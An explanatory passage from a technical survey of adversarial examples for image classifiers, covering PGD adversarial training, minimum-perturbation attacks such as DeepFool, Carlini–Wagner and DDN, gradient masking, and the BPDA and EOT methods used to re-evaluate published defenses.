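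A model with two weights, u and v, shows the problem. Suppose there are two possible perturbations, with losses 1 + u + 2v and 1 + u − 2v. Both weights start at zero, so the losses tie at 1. The gradient of the first loss is (1, 2). A step of −t(1, 2) lowers the first loss by 5t but raises the second by 3t, so the worst-case loss goes up. Reducing u alone by t would have lowered both losses by t.

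The original proof showed that φ rises when the weights move along the gradient. Where φ has no kink, it therefore falls when the weights move in the opposite direction, but this doesn't follow at a tie, where φ can have a kink.

Latorre and colleagues propose Danskin's Descent Direction, a method that uses several adversarial examples to approximate the direction that lowers the worst-case loss fastest. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains that the method uses several because making a model less sensitive to one may leave it more sensitive to others. Latorre and colleagues concede that ordinary PGD training still works better for networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales activations using each batch's statistics. They say current theory can't explain why.

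Real networks also fail the theorem's conditions because ReLU units have a kink at zero, so the loss is not differentiable everywhere. Mądry and colleagues argue that training will almost never land exactly on a kink, and *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) cites a more general version of the theorem that allows for kinks.

The more serious problem is that PGD finds local maxima, while even the general version requires a global maximum. A worse solution can give a useless training direction, or none at all if its gradient is zero. Mądry and colleagues reply that a local maximum is the maximum over some smaller region, so the update at least makes progress against an attacker confined to that region.

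The case for PGD training is therefore mainly experimental. The loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during Mądry and colleagues' training, and the resulting models withstood years of attacks. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) also states that the theorem doesn't strictly apply but the method works in practice, at least against the kind of perturbation used in training.

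### What the path of an attack reveals

Most evaluations use only the end result of PGD, but the intermediate points might also contain information about robustness. *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, from August 2026, tested this on small convolutional networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing. One network was trained normally, and two were trained on a mixture of unaltered images and 20-step PGD examples, with budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. The table gives their accuracy under 20-step PGD with three restarts.

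| Training | Unaltered images | Attack with ε = 0.1 | Attack with ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| PGD, ε = 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| PGD, ε = 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

For each network, the study recorded one attack on each of 3,000 correctly classified images. It measured the loss at every step, the cosine similarity between successive gradients, and the first step at which the prediction became wrong.

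The average loss rose almost identically for the two robust networks. This is weak evidence that loss curves can't reveal robustness, because the curves come from attacks with ε = 0.1, where the two networks are almost equally robust. The study also recorded attacks with ε = 0.2 but doesn't show those curves.

The result for gradient directions is more convincing. At the first step, the average similarity was 0.758 for the network trained with ε = 0.1 and 0.198 for the one trained with ε = 0.2. The two networks had nearly the same accuracy at this budget but very different paths, and the one with less consistent gradients was slightly more robust. A steady path is therefore not a sign of robustness, at least for this small network and dataset.

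The study found that the number of steps before failure separated the networks best. This measure is close to robust accuracy, because the network still classifies an image correctly if the image never fails during the attack. It also can't separate the two robust networks by much at ε = 0.1. Their accuracies imply that about 85% and 89% of the images they classified correctly survived even the stronger attack with three restarts.

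## Finding the smallest perturbation that works

PGD tests a model at one budget. Often nobody knows which budget matters, or an experimenter wants to compare models over a range of budgets or find the inputs a model is closest to misclassifying. The smallest-change problem suits these purposes because the smallest distance for each input determines whether an attack can succeed at any given budget.

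Researchers usually plot these distances as a curve of accuracy against ε. The height at each ε is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which the attack found no error within ε. The curve starts at the ordinary accuracy when ε is zero and never rises. The area under it equals the average distance to the nearest known error, if inputs the model already gets wrong count as distance zero. Two models with the same average can therefore have very different curves.

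Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) measured such curves for three kinds of model in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*. The table gives accuracy (%) at two ℓ2 distances on each dataset.

| Training | MNIST, ε = 1.5 | MNIST, ε = 2.0 | CIFAR-10, ε = 0.5 | CIFAR-10, ε = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.8 | 9.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Mądry and colleagues' PGD training | 67.3 | 38.6 | 56.1 | 24.4 |
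| Training on the nearest errors | 87.2 | 74.8 | 67.6 | 39.9 |

On MNIST, the last model leads the PGD-trained one by 20 points at ε = 1.5 and by 36 at ε = 2.0. A test at one budget would have missed this widening gap. The comparison is a little unfair because Mądry and colleagues trained their models against ℓ∞ perturbations, while this test uses ℓ2.

Finding the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification is harder than finding the one that most increases the loss within a size limit. PGD enforces the limit by projection, but no simple formula gives the nearest image that a network misclassifies.

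### A price on distance

Szegedy and colleagues got round this by replacing the condition on the label with a penalty. For a target label t, they minimised

c‖δ‖ + L(x + δ, t), with every pixel between 0 and 1

The first term keeps the perturbation small, the second pulls the prediction towards t, and c sets their relative weight. For a given c, they minimised the sum with L-BFGS, an algorithm that estimates a function's curvature from its recent gradients. Its box-constrained version keeps each variable within fixed limits. They then checked the label, changed c and ran the minimisation again.

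The best value of c is the largest one for which the attack still succeeds. A smaller c puts less weight on the distance term, so the attack changes the input more than it needs to, while a c that is too large leaves the label unchanged. The paper specifies the smallest c, which looks like a slip. Searching for the largest c would find the true minimum perturbation if the loss were convex, but a network's loss is not convex, so the result is an approximation.

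The attack succeeded on every MNIST training digit. Szegedy and colleagues measured distortion as the root-mean-square change per pixel. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so multiplying the distortion by √784 = 28 gives the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation.

| MNIST model | Test error | Average distortion | Average ℓ2 size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, light weight penalty | 7.4% | 0.062 | 1.7 |
| Linear, medium weight penalty | 9.4% | 0.10 | 2.8 |
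| Linear, heavy weight penalty | 20% | 0.14 | 3.9 |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 | 1.6 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 | 1.8 |
| Classifier on autoencoder features | 1.9% | 0.086 | 2.4 |

Penalising large weights more than doubled the distortion needed to fool the linear models, but nearly tripled their test error. For comparison, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made digits almost unreadable, yet a network still classified 51% of them correctly. On AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier, the average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065, or less than two steps on a 255-step intensity scale.

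### DeepFool

For a linear model there is a formula after all. In the toy model the margin between A and B is 2x1 − 2x2. At (0.6, 0.4) it equals 0.4, and its gradient is w = (2, −2). The reasoning that gave the best single step under each norm also gives the shortest distance at which this margin reaches zero:

ℓ2: 0.4/‖w‖2 = 0.4/2.828 = 0.141

ℓ∞: 0.4/‖w‖1 = 0.4/4 = 0.1

ℓ1: 0.4/max|w_i| = 0.4/2 = 0.2

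The shortest ℓ2 perturbation is (−0.1, 0.1), which goes straight at the boundary and meets it at (0.5, 0.5).

Following the cross-entropy gradient takes a perturbation of ℓ2 length 0.143. Class C's small contribution turns the path about 9° away from the perpendicular, so it meets the boundary at (0.485, 0.485) instead. Moving towards C also narrows the gap between A and B, but by less per unit length. Both gradients have the same signs, so the ℓ∞ distance is 0.1 either way.

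The difference is tiny here, but in general the cross-entropy gradient points along the shortest path to the decision boundary only when a single wrong class dominates.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, applied the formula to networks by treating every boundary as flat near the current point. Their ℓ2 attack works as follows, with y as the model's original prediction:

1. For each other class k, compute the margin m_k = z_y − z_k and its gradient w_k.
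2. Estimate the distance to that class's boundary as |m_k|/‖w_k‖2, and pick the class with the shortest distance.
3. Move by −(m_k/‖w_k‖2²) · w_k.
4. If the prediction is still y, repeat from the new point.
5. Multiply the whole perturbation by 1.02, to push the image off the boundary and across it.

In the toy model, the estimated distances are 0.141 for B and 0.696 for C, so the attack moves toward B and reaches it in one step. The nearest class isn't always the one with the second-highest score, because a lower-scoring class can be closer if its margin falls more steeply. The ℓ∞ version divides by ‖w_k‖1 instead and changes every input coordinate by the same amount, in the direction given by the sign of the corresponding entry of w_k.

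How well DeepFool works on a curved boundary depends on which way it curves. For example, the margins 3 − 4δ + δ² and 3 − 2δ − δ², which depend on a single input, both start at 3 and reach zero at δ = 1. The first flattens as it falls, so DeepFool moves to 0.75, then 0.975, then 0.9997, and multiplying by 1.02 takes it past 1. The second steepens as it falls, so the first step goes to 1.5. The attack stops there because the prediction has changed, even though the perturbation is 50% larger than necessary.

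Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that the method is greedy and isn't guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation. But it is fast and usually needed fewer than three rounds. The table shows the average ℓ2 size of the perturbation as a fraction of the image's ℓ2 norm, with the time per image in brackets.

| Network | DeepFool | FGSM | L-BFGS attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 (110 ms) | 1.0 (20 ms) | 0.25 (over 4 s) |
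| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.030 (220 ms) | 0.13 (50 ms) | 0.039 (over 7 s) |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 (1,100 ms) | 0.12 (180 ms) | 0.024 (over 50 s) |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 (800 ms) | 0.047 (80 ms) | not given |

The comparison with DeepFool puts FGSM at a disadvantage, because FGSM is built for ℓ∞ and had to use one budget for all images, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured ℓ∞ sizes instead, FGSM's perturbations were about two to three times as large as DeepFool's. The comparison with L-BFGS is more informative. DeepFool found slightly smaller perturbations than L-BFGS in a small fraction of the time.

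### Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack

Carlini and Wagner went back to the penalty and made it work much better. Their attack minimises

‖δ‖2² + c · f(x + δ)

where f is their targeted logit loss and c now multiplies the loss, so the attacker wants the smallest c that succeeds.

The toy model shows what c does. With target B and κ = 0, the attacker minimises

‖δ‖2² + c · max(0.4 + 2δ1 − 2δ2, 0)

For c below 0.1, the solution is δ = (−c, c). With c = 0.05, the point moves to (0.55, 0.45), halfway to the boundary, and the attack fails. With c = 0.1, it reaches the boundary. A larger c gives the same solution because f is zero everywhere beyond the boundary. Cross-entropy, however, keeps falling after the label changes, so with that loss a larger c gives a larger perturbation.

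On a real network, a large c somewhat worsens the result even with the logit loss, because the first steps are driven by the loss rather than the distance. Taking the smallest c that succeeded gave a perturbation within 5% of the best one 70% of the time, and within 30% of it 98% of the time.

The full attack has these steps:

1. Replace the pixels with w, using the tanh formula that keeps them valid.
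2. For a fixed c, adjust w with Adam for up to 10,000 steps.
3. Lower c if the attack succeeded and raise it if it failed, in a binary search of 20 rounds.
4. Round each pixel to the nearest of the 256 levels that an image file can store.
5. If the rounding spoils the result, repair it by changing one pixel at a time.

The rounding matters because these perturbations are so small. It rarely affects FGSM at ε = 0.1, but it erases any change of less than half an intensity level. The repair never failed in Carlini and Wagner's experiments. They also describe restarting the search from random points no farther from the original than the closest adversarial example found so far. Gradient descent, with or without momentum, matched Adam's results but took longer. Adam came within 5% of its final result in the first 1,000 steps 92% of the time, so the later steps mainly help in the slower cases.

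The ℓ∞ norm needs a different penalty. It counts only the largest change, so its gradient shrinks the change to one pixel while the change to another grows, and the attack goes back and forth between them. Carlini and Wagner penalise every change above a threshold, and they lower the threshold by 10% whenever all the changes fit under it. They claim that flipping the lowest bit of each pixel is enough to give an ImageNet photograph any label. Their results support this for untargeted attacks, where the largest change averages 0.004, or about 1/255. The average is 0.006 for random targets and 0.01 for the least likely targets, which is more than flipping the lowest bit can produce.

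Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack found smaller average distances than DeepFool: 1.36 instead of 2.11 on MNIST, 0.17 instead of 0.85 on CIFAR-10, and 0.32 instead of 0.91 on ImageNet. Part of the advantage comes from trying many target classes and keeping the closest result. Rony and colleagues ran a single untargeted attack per image on the same ImageNet architecture, and DeepFool did better, with 0.38 against 0.47, although it failed on 1.5% of images. Averages from different papers are not safe to compare, since DeepFool's ImageNet average was 0.91 in one paper and 0.38 in the other.

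### Changing as few inputs as possible

Under the ℓ0 norm the question becomes which inputs to change, and the gradient of the norm is no help because a count doesn't vary smoothly. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, ranked the inputs with the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every class score with respect to every input. For target t, each input i gets two numbers:

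α_i = ∂z_t/∂x_i, the effect on the target's score

β_i = Σ_{j≠t} ∂z_j/∂x_i, the combined effect on all the other scores

An input is worth raising if α_i is positive and β_i is negative, and its score is then α_i|β_i|. These scores form the saliency map that gives the attack its usual name, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA).

Few single pixels pass both tests, so the attack considers pairs, adding the two pixels' α values and their β values. In the paper's example, one pixel has α = 5 and β = 0.1, and another has α = −0.5 and β = −6. Each fails alone, but together they have α = 4.5 and β = −5.9, which gives a rank of about 26.6. The attack sets the best pair to full intensity, removes both pixels from the list and recomputes the Jacobian. It repeats these steps until the model predicts t or the limit on changed pixels is reached.

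Papernot and colleagues made 270,000 attempts to turn MNIST digits into adversarial examples, changing at most 14.5% of the pixels in each. They succeeded 97.10% of the time and changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or 32 of 784. Darkening pixels instead of brightening them worked 64.7% of the time. They also showed altered digits to people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. People named about 90% of the digits correctly when distortion was at most about 14%, compared with 95.3% for unaltered digits. Above that level, they named 71% correctly.

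The ranking can reject a change that would work, even in the toy model. Raising x2 from 0.4 to just over 0.6 is enough to reach B, but it also raises A's logit slightly, so β is positive and the attack rejects the move. It also rejects x1 and the pair, which leaves it with no changes to make. The prediction depends on the gap between B's and A's logits, while the test requires the sum of the other logits to fall. Computing the Jacobian from the softmax probabilities would fix this case, at the risk of the saturation that made this attack fail on distilled networks.

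Another remedy is to weight the classes. In *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks*, Combey, Loison and colleagues (2020) factor the output probabilities and the input values into the ranking. They report that their attacks are more than 50 times faster than Carlini and Wagner's ℓ0 attack on CIFAR-10, with competitive results in some cases.

Carlini and Wagner's ℓ0 attack works in the opposite direction from JSMA, starting with every pixel free to change. It runs the ℓ2 attack, then multiplies each pixel's change by its gradient to estimate how much that pixel contributed. It freezes the least useful pixel at its original value and repeats the process until the ℓ2 attack can no longer find an adversarial example. On MNIST with random targets, it changed 16 pixels on average, while the two versions of JSMA changed 45 and 56. JSMA can't handle ImageNet because searching over pairs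 of pixels would take about 2^36 operations per step. Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded on every ImageNet image, changing an average of 48 pixels out of almost 90,000 for untargeted attacks and 410 for random targets.

### Doing without the search over c

The search over c is what makes the penalty methods slow, and it is hard to skip. Rony and colleagues found that the best c for individual MNIST images ranged from 2^(−11) to 2^5, a factor of 65,536. Their attack, decoupled direction and norm (DDN), drops the penalty and adjusts the length of the perturbation directly:

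1. Start with δ = 0 and a length of ε = 1.
2. Add to δ a step along the normalised cross-entropy gradient.
3. Multiply ε by 0.95 if the model misclassified the last image, and by 1.05 if it didn't.
4. Rescale δ to length ε, then clip and round the pixels.
5. After the last step, return the smallest perturbation that worked.

The factor of 0.95 comes from the image format. After 100 reductions, a length of 1 shrinks to 0.006, about 1.5/255, which is short enough that rounding can leave only one pixel changed, by one level. When the attack alternates between the two sides of the boundary, each pair of steps multiplies the length by 0.95 × 1.05 = 0.9975, so the search gets finer.

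Rony and colleagues timed the attacks on 1,000 images per dataset, using nine rounds of search for Carlini and Wagner's attack instead of twenty.

| Dataset | Carlini–Wagner: mean ℓ2 | Gradients per image | Total time | DDN, 100 steps: mean ℓ2 | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.396 | 54,007 | 857 s | 1.456 | 1.5 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.154 | 36,009 | 1,793 s | 0.150 | 4.7 s |
| ImageNet | 0.469 | 21,309 | 35.5 hours | 0.383 | 594 s |

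DDN succeeded on 99.6% of ImageNet images with 100 steps and on all of them with 300. Even with 1,000 steps, DDN performed slightly worse than Carlini and Wagner's attack on MNIST.

Using cross-entropy makes DDN slightly less accurate. With three or more classes, the gradient need not line up with δ where the sphere of radius ε just touches the boundary, although Rony and colleagues argue that it does. In the toy model, δ stops turning at a distance of about 0.143 rather than 0.141.

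The attack is fast enough to use in training, and Rony and colleagues used it to train the most robust model in their curves. For each training example, the method searches for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification and caps its size at 2.4 on MNIST and 1 on CIFAR-10, rather than maximizing the loss within a budget. Each weight update still takes 100 attack steps.

The fast adaptive boundary attack, or FAB, builds on DeepFool. At each step it treats the boundary as flat and projects onto it, while keeping pixel values within their limits and biasing the step towards the original image. After crossing the boundary, where DeepFool would stop, FAB steps back towards the original and tries again. This would correct the example in which DeepFool went 50% too far. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) reports smaller perturbations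 on average than earlier attacks for a limited amount of computation, under the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms.

The fast minimum-norm attack keeps DDN's growing and shrinking length. While the image is still correctly classified, though, it uses the margin and its gradient to estimate how far away the boundary is, and sets the length accordingly. It also covers ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ∞. For ℓ0 alone, σ-zero replaces the count of changed inputs with a smooth stand-in:

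Σ_i δ_i²/(δ_i² + σ)

Each term is zero for an unchanged input and close to 1 for a clearly changed one. With σ = 0.001, a change of 0.2 gives a term of 0.98. The sum has a gradient, so the attack can lower it by gradient descent. The attack also resets the smallest changes to zero as it runs.

### Why every distance is an upper bound

An adversarial example at distance 0.2 shows that the nearest one is at most 0.2 away, but a closer one may exist. All these attacks follow local gradients on a surface with many local minima, so they can miss the nearest example. The distance they report is therefore an upper bound on the true minimum, and the accuracy they measure at each ε is an upper bound on the model's true accuracy under attack.

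The error can be large enough to reverse a ranking. Rony and colleagues attacked two robust MNIST models with three methods, then kept the smallest perturbation found for each image. The table gives the mean ℓ2 distance over successful attacks, with the accuracy at ε = 1.5 in brackets.

| Attack | PGD-trained model | DDN-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 4.96 (93.1%) | 3.94 (92.7%) |
| Carlini–Wagner | 2.08 (73.0%) | 2.52 (88.0%) |
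| DDN, 1,000 steps | 1.84 (69.9%) | 2.49 (87.6%) |
| Smallest of the three | 1.69 (67.3%) | 2.45 (87.2%) |

The stronger attacks show that the PGD-trained model is clearly the less robust of the two, although DeepFool ranks it as the more robust. DeepFool overstated the model's average distance almost threefold, and that average excludes the 8.4% of images on which DeepFool found no adversarial example. An average over successes can look better or worse just because the attack failed on the hard cases, so Rony and colleagues also report a median that counts each failure as the distance to a plain grey image.

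Combining attacks, as in the last row, tightens the bound even when one attack is best on average. DDN alone gave 1.84 on the PGD-trained model, and adding two attacks that did worse lowered this to 1.69.

A lower bound on the size of the smallest perturbation that works requires a proof. One can be built from the limits Szegedy and colleagues give on how much each layer of AlexNet can stretch a change in its input. Leaving out the normalisation layers, these limits multiply to about 800,000. An image with a margin of 10 would then be safe from any perturbation shorter than 10/(√2 × 800,000), or about 0.000009. This bound is many thousands of times smaller than the perturbations their attack found, and the true minimum lies between the two.

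## Recognising and repairing gradients that mislead

An attack may fail because the model is robust or because the gradient it followed was useless. Accuracy under attack stays high either way. Researchers call it gradient masking when adversarial examples exist within the perturbation budget but the model's gradients don't lead to them.

Rounding the inputs is enough to make the gradient misleading. Suppose the toy model first rounds both inputs to the nearest multiple of 0.1. It still predicts A at (0.6, 0.4), but a tiny change in either input now has no effect. The gradient is zero, so FGSM doesn't move the input and PGD stays wherever it starts. With ε = 0.16, however, an attacker can still reach (0.44, 0.56), which the model rounds to (0.4, 0.6) and labels B.

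### Three causes

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner distinguish three causes of "obfuscated gradients", their term for gradient masking that follows from a defense's design. A network can also learn to mask its gradients during training, as in catastrophic overfitting.

The first cause is an operation without a useful derivative. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 and 0.69 both become 1111110000. The derivative is zero except at the jumps from one level to the next, where it doesn't exist. Numerical errors can have the same effect, as they did with defensive distillation.

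The second cause of misleading gradients is randomness at test time. One defense enlarges a 299 × 299 image to a random size of up to 330 × 330, then pads it with zeros to 331 × 331, with the image at a random position. A gradient computed for one size and position may be wrong for the next.

The third is very deep or repeated computation. PixelDefend uses a generative model to change an image, step by step, into a more probable one before classifying it. Over 100 steps, a gradient scaled by 0.8 at each step would shrink to about 2 × 10^(−10) of its original size, and one scaled by 1.2 would grow by a factor of about 80 million.

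### Warning signs

Most of the warning signs are cases where an attack does worse than a weaker one. An iterative attack could take FGSM's single step and stop, so it should never do worse than FGSM. If it does, it has probably got stuck or its steps are badly chosen.

An attacker with full access can run any black-box attack, so a black-box attack should not beat the best white-box one. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training failed this check: its accuracy was 80% under the white-box attack from its original evaluation but only 67% on adversarial examples transferred from another model.

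Gradients are also suspect if random search finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses, because random noise is much weaker than a perturbation aligned with the gradient. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying at least 100,000 random points within the perturbation budget.

An attacker with an unlimited budget can turn every image grey, so accuracy should fall to zero. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) discusses a defense that still had nearly 40% accuracy at ε = 0.5. The paper that proposed the defense had cited the same accuracy curve as evidence against masking because it fell quickly as ε grew, but it should have reached zero.

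Finally, the loss should rise as the attack runs. A larger budget should never make the attack less successful, because it allows every perturbation that a smaller one does. When Tramèr and colleagues ran 400 steps of PGD on a model with deliberately discontinuous activations, the loss fluctuated widely, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance.

Passing these checks doesn't rule out masking, as Athalye and colleagues acknowledge.

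### Replacing a function in the backward pass

Many defenses process the input with a function q before classifying it. The chain rule gives the gradient of the loss as

∇_x L(q(x)) = J_q(x)ᵀ ∇L(q(x))

where J_q is the Jacobian of q, and ∇L(q(x)) is the classifier's own input gradient at the processed image. If q involves rounding, J_q is zero almost everywhere. Backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA, replaces J_q with the Jacobian of a smooth function s that is close to q:

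g ≈ J_s(x)ᵀ ∇L(q(x))

If q changes images only slightly, as JPEG compression does, the attacker can use s(x) = x. J_s is then the identity, and the approximate gradient is ∇L(q(x)). In the rounding example, this is (−0.939, 0.690), the gradient of the original toy model. One signed step of 0.16 then reaches B.

Thermometer encoding needs a different substitute. For level k of l, Athalye and colleagues use

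s_k(x) = min(max(x − k/l, 0), 1)

Rounding this up gives the encoding exactly. (The paper says to round down, but that would give zero for every pixel value below 1, so it looks like a mistake.) The slope is 1 for levels below the pixel value and 0 for levels above it, so the pixel's gradient is the sum of the gradients for the entries in its encoding that equal 1.

The forward pass still uses the real q, so the attack uses the defended model's actual output. Using s in both passes didn't work against PixelDefend and was many times less effective against thermometer encoding.

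BPDA is justified when s follows the trend of q over distances comparable to the attack's steps. The derivative of s can then be more useful than the exact derivative of q. For example, q(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x) never differs from x by more than 0.01, but its slope varies between −9 and 11. For steps much longer than the sine's period, the constant slope of s(x) = x better predicts how q changes. BPDA can therefore help even when q is differentiable, although its approximate gradients often require more steps.

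BPDA fails when no smooth function approximates q closely enough. One detector in the 2020 review counts how many attack steps it takes to change a prediction, and its designers tried a BPDA attack on that count, which was ineffective. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that BPDA only suits functions that are already almost differentiable.

A trained substitute can also fail. *Keep It Real* (2025) used a U-Net, a network that maps images to images, to approximate a purifier in the backward pass. On 100 images, the resulting attack was about as effective as random noise, and accuracy was slightly higher than without it.

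### Averaging over randomness

For a randomised defense, the attacker can raise the average loss over the random transformations t. If their distribution doesn't depend on x, the gradient of the average is the average of the gradients:

∇ E_t[L(t(x))] = E_t[∇L(t(x))] ≈ (1/n) Σ ∇L(t_i(x))

This is expectation over transformation, or EOT. The attacker draws n transformations at each step and averages their gradients.

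Averaging more draws gives the right sign more often. Suppose one component of the gradient averages 0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.05 between draws. If the draws are normally distributed, a single draw has the right sign about 58% of the time. The average of 40 draws has the right sign about 90% of the time, and the average of 100 about 98%.

If the probabilities depend on the input, the exact gradient has a second term:

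∇ Σ_t p(t|x) L(t(x)) = Σ_t p(t|x) ∇L(t(x)) + Σ_t L(t(x)) ∇p(t|x)

Stochastic activation pruning is a defense of this kind, because the probability that it drops a unit depends on the unit's value. Averaging ten gradients per step omits the second term, but the attack still reduced the model's accuracy to 0% at ε = 0.031, so the omission did not seriously weaken the attack in this case.

If a defense averages a model's outputs, the attacker also has to compute gradients through that average instead of averaging finished perturbations. Mixup inference blends each input with other images and averages the model's outputs. The original evaluation averaged the perturbations from several PGD runs, which left about 57% accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues instead differentiated through the blending at every step, and accuracy fell to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% of the same model without the defense.

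Even a good average doesn't help if the loss is wrong. "The Odds are Odd" rejects an input if its logits change too much when it adds noise. PGD with EOT made the adversarial examples withstand noise, but it also made the model unusually confident, which the detector noticed. The successful attack picked a normal image x_t from another class and matched its logits:

minimise ‖z(x + δ) − z(x_t)‖2²

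With this loss, the simpler version of the detector caught 17% of the attacks and the stronger version caught 10%. With EOT added, the detector caught none.

### Nine defenses from 2018

ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted nine defenses that claimed white-box robustness without a formal proof. Athalye and colleagues applied these methods to all nine and found that seven had obfuscated gradients.

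| Defense | Cause | Accuracy its authors reported | Accuracy in the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | No useful derivative | 50% | 0% |
| Image transformations | No useful derivative, randomness | Over 60% | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (a detector) | No useful derivative | Not given | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Randomness | Not given | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Randomness | 32.8% | 0% |
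| PixelDefend | Deep computation | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Deep computation | Not given | 55% |

The datasets and budgets vary between rows. The review counts the first six defenses as completely broken and Defense-GAN as partly broken. It could not disprove the claims made for the other two, adversarial training with PGD and a related method.

"Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization" tested its random resizing defense by attacking a small, fixed set of sizes and positions, and dismissed a larger attack as "computationally impossible". EOT with freshly drawn sizes and positions broke the defense, even when an attack counted as successful only if it fooled the model all ten times it was tried.

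Defense-GAN replaces each image with a close match from a generator G, then classifies the match. Athalye and colleagues tried a third correction, reparameterisation, which avoids differentiating through the search for the match by writing the adversarial image as G(z) and optimising z. An ideal search would leave this image unchanged, because G can already produce it. They found such adversarial images, but Defense-GAN's imperfect search altered them enough to spoil the attack. Their BPDA attack succeeded 45% of the time. The defence's success in the other 55% of cases therefore depends on errors in the search, which is a weak basis for claiming robustness.

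Masking can also undermine adversarial training. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training had 30% accuracy under the new attack, while adversarial training alone had about 50%. The attack used in training was too weak to produce the examples the model needed.

### Thirteen defenses from 2020

By 2020, nearly all papers proposing new defenses included an adaptive attack, one designed for that specific defense. Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen defenses from leading conferences and substantially weakened the claims for all of them. The table gives accuracy under attack unless otherwise noted.

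| Defense | Original evaluation | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all, adversarially trained | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| The Odds are Odd | Detected 71.4% of attacks | Detected 0% |
| Generative classifiers, CIFAR-10 | Not given | 0% |
| Sparse Fourier transform | Over 75% with 55 pixels changed | Median attack changed 14.8 pixels |
| Max-Mahalanobis loss | 24% | Under 0.5% |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | Under 5% |
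| Ensemble diversity | 48.4% | 0% |
| EMPIR, mixed-precision models | 13.5% at ε = 0.1 | 1.5% at ε = 0.031 |
| Temporal dependency, for speech | Not given | All attacks succeeded |
| Mixup inference | About 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net, adversarially trained | 50% | 32% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training, generative version | 55% | 37% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | Not given | 0%, with no attacks detected |

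Twelve of the thirteen groups of authors replied and confirmed the results. The reviewers chose defenses to illustrate different ideas, so the sample isn't random, but they report every defense they originally selected.

k-winners-take-all masks gradients on purpose. It sets all but the largest activations in each layer to zero, so the loss consists of tiny plateaus separated by jumps. The model isn't random, but averaging helped here too. At each step, Tramèr and colleagues estimated the average gradient from 20,000 random perturbations of the image, which smoothed out the jumps.

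Ensemble diversity, by contrast, had no obvious source of gradient masking. The original evaluation used only ten PGD steps. Tripling the step size reduced accuracy from 48% to 26%. Increasing the number of steps to 50 reduced it to 20%, and 250 steps reduced it to 10%. Repeating the attack three times reduced it to 7%, and a different attack that follows the decision boundary reduced it to 0%.

ME-Net shows the limits of the standard corrections. It drops random pixels and then reconstructs the image, and the original evaluation used BPDA with the identity. Adding EOT with 40 draws reduced the accuracy of the model without adversarial training from 35% to 15%. Tramèr and colleagues then found that the reconstruction barely restored the dropped pixels, so the identity was a poor approximation. But the attack worked slightly worse when they approximated only the reconstruction and differentiated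 through the pixel dropping. They also attacked the classifier on its own and could not reduce its accuracy below 10%, which suggests that some of the remaining accuracy is real.

### Purification with diffusion models

The most important re-evaluations since 2024 concern diffusion purification. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images in many small steps. When used as a defense, it adds noise meant to mask the perturbation, then removes the noise before classification. This makes the defense random and very deep.

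The main obstacle is memory, because backpropagation normally stores the intermediate results of every step, and there can be hundreds of steps. The original evaluation of DiffPure, the best-known defense of this kind, used the adjoint method, which needs little memory but only approximates the gradient. *ADBM* (2024) found that later tests were also inadequate, because one still approximated the gradient and another used too few attack steps or random draws. *Adversarial Guided Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2024) uses PGD with EOT because earlier work had found AutoAttack unreliable for these defenses.

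Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, compute the exact gradient by trading time for memory. They save only the image x_t and the random noise at each step. Working backwards, they rerun one step D at a time with the same noise and apply the chain rule:

∂L/∂x_t = ∂L/∂x_(t−1) · ∂D(x_t, noise_t)/∂x_t

The memory for backpropagation then doesn't grow with the number of steps. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, their attack left a DiffPure-type defense with 45.69% accuracy, while the original paper reported 70.64%. The attack left 7.84% accuracy for a defense that purifies with an energy-based model.

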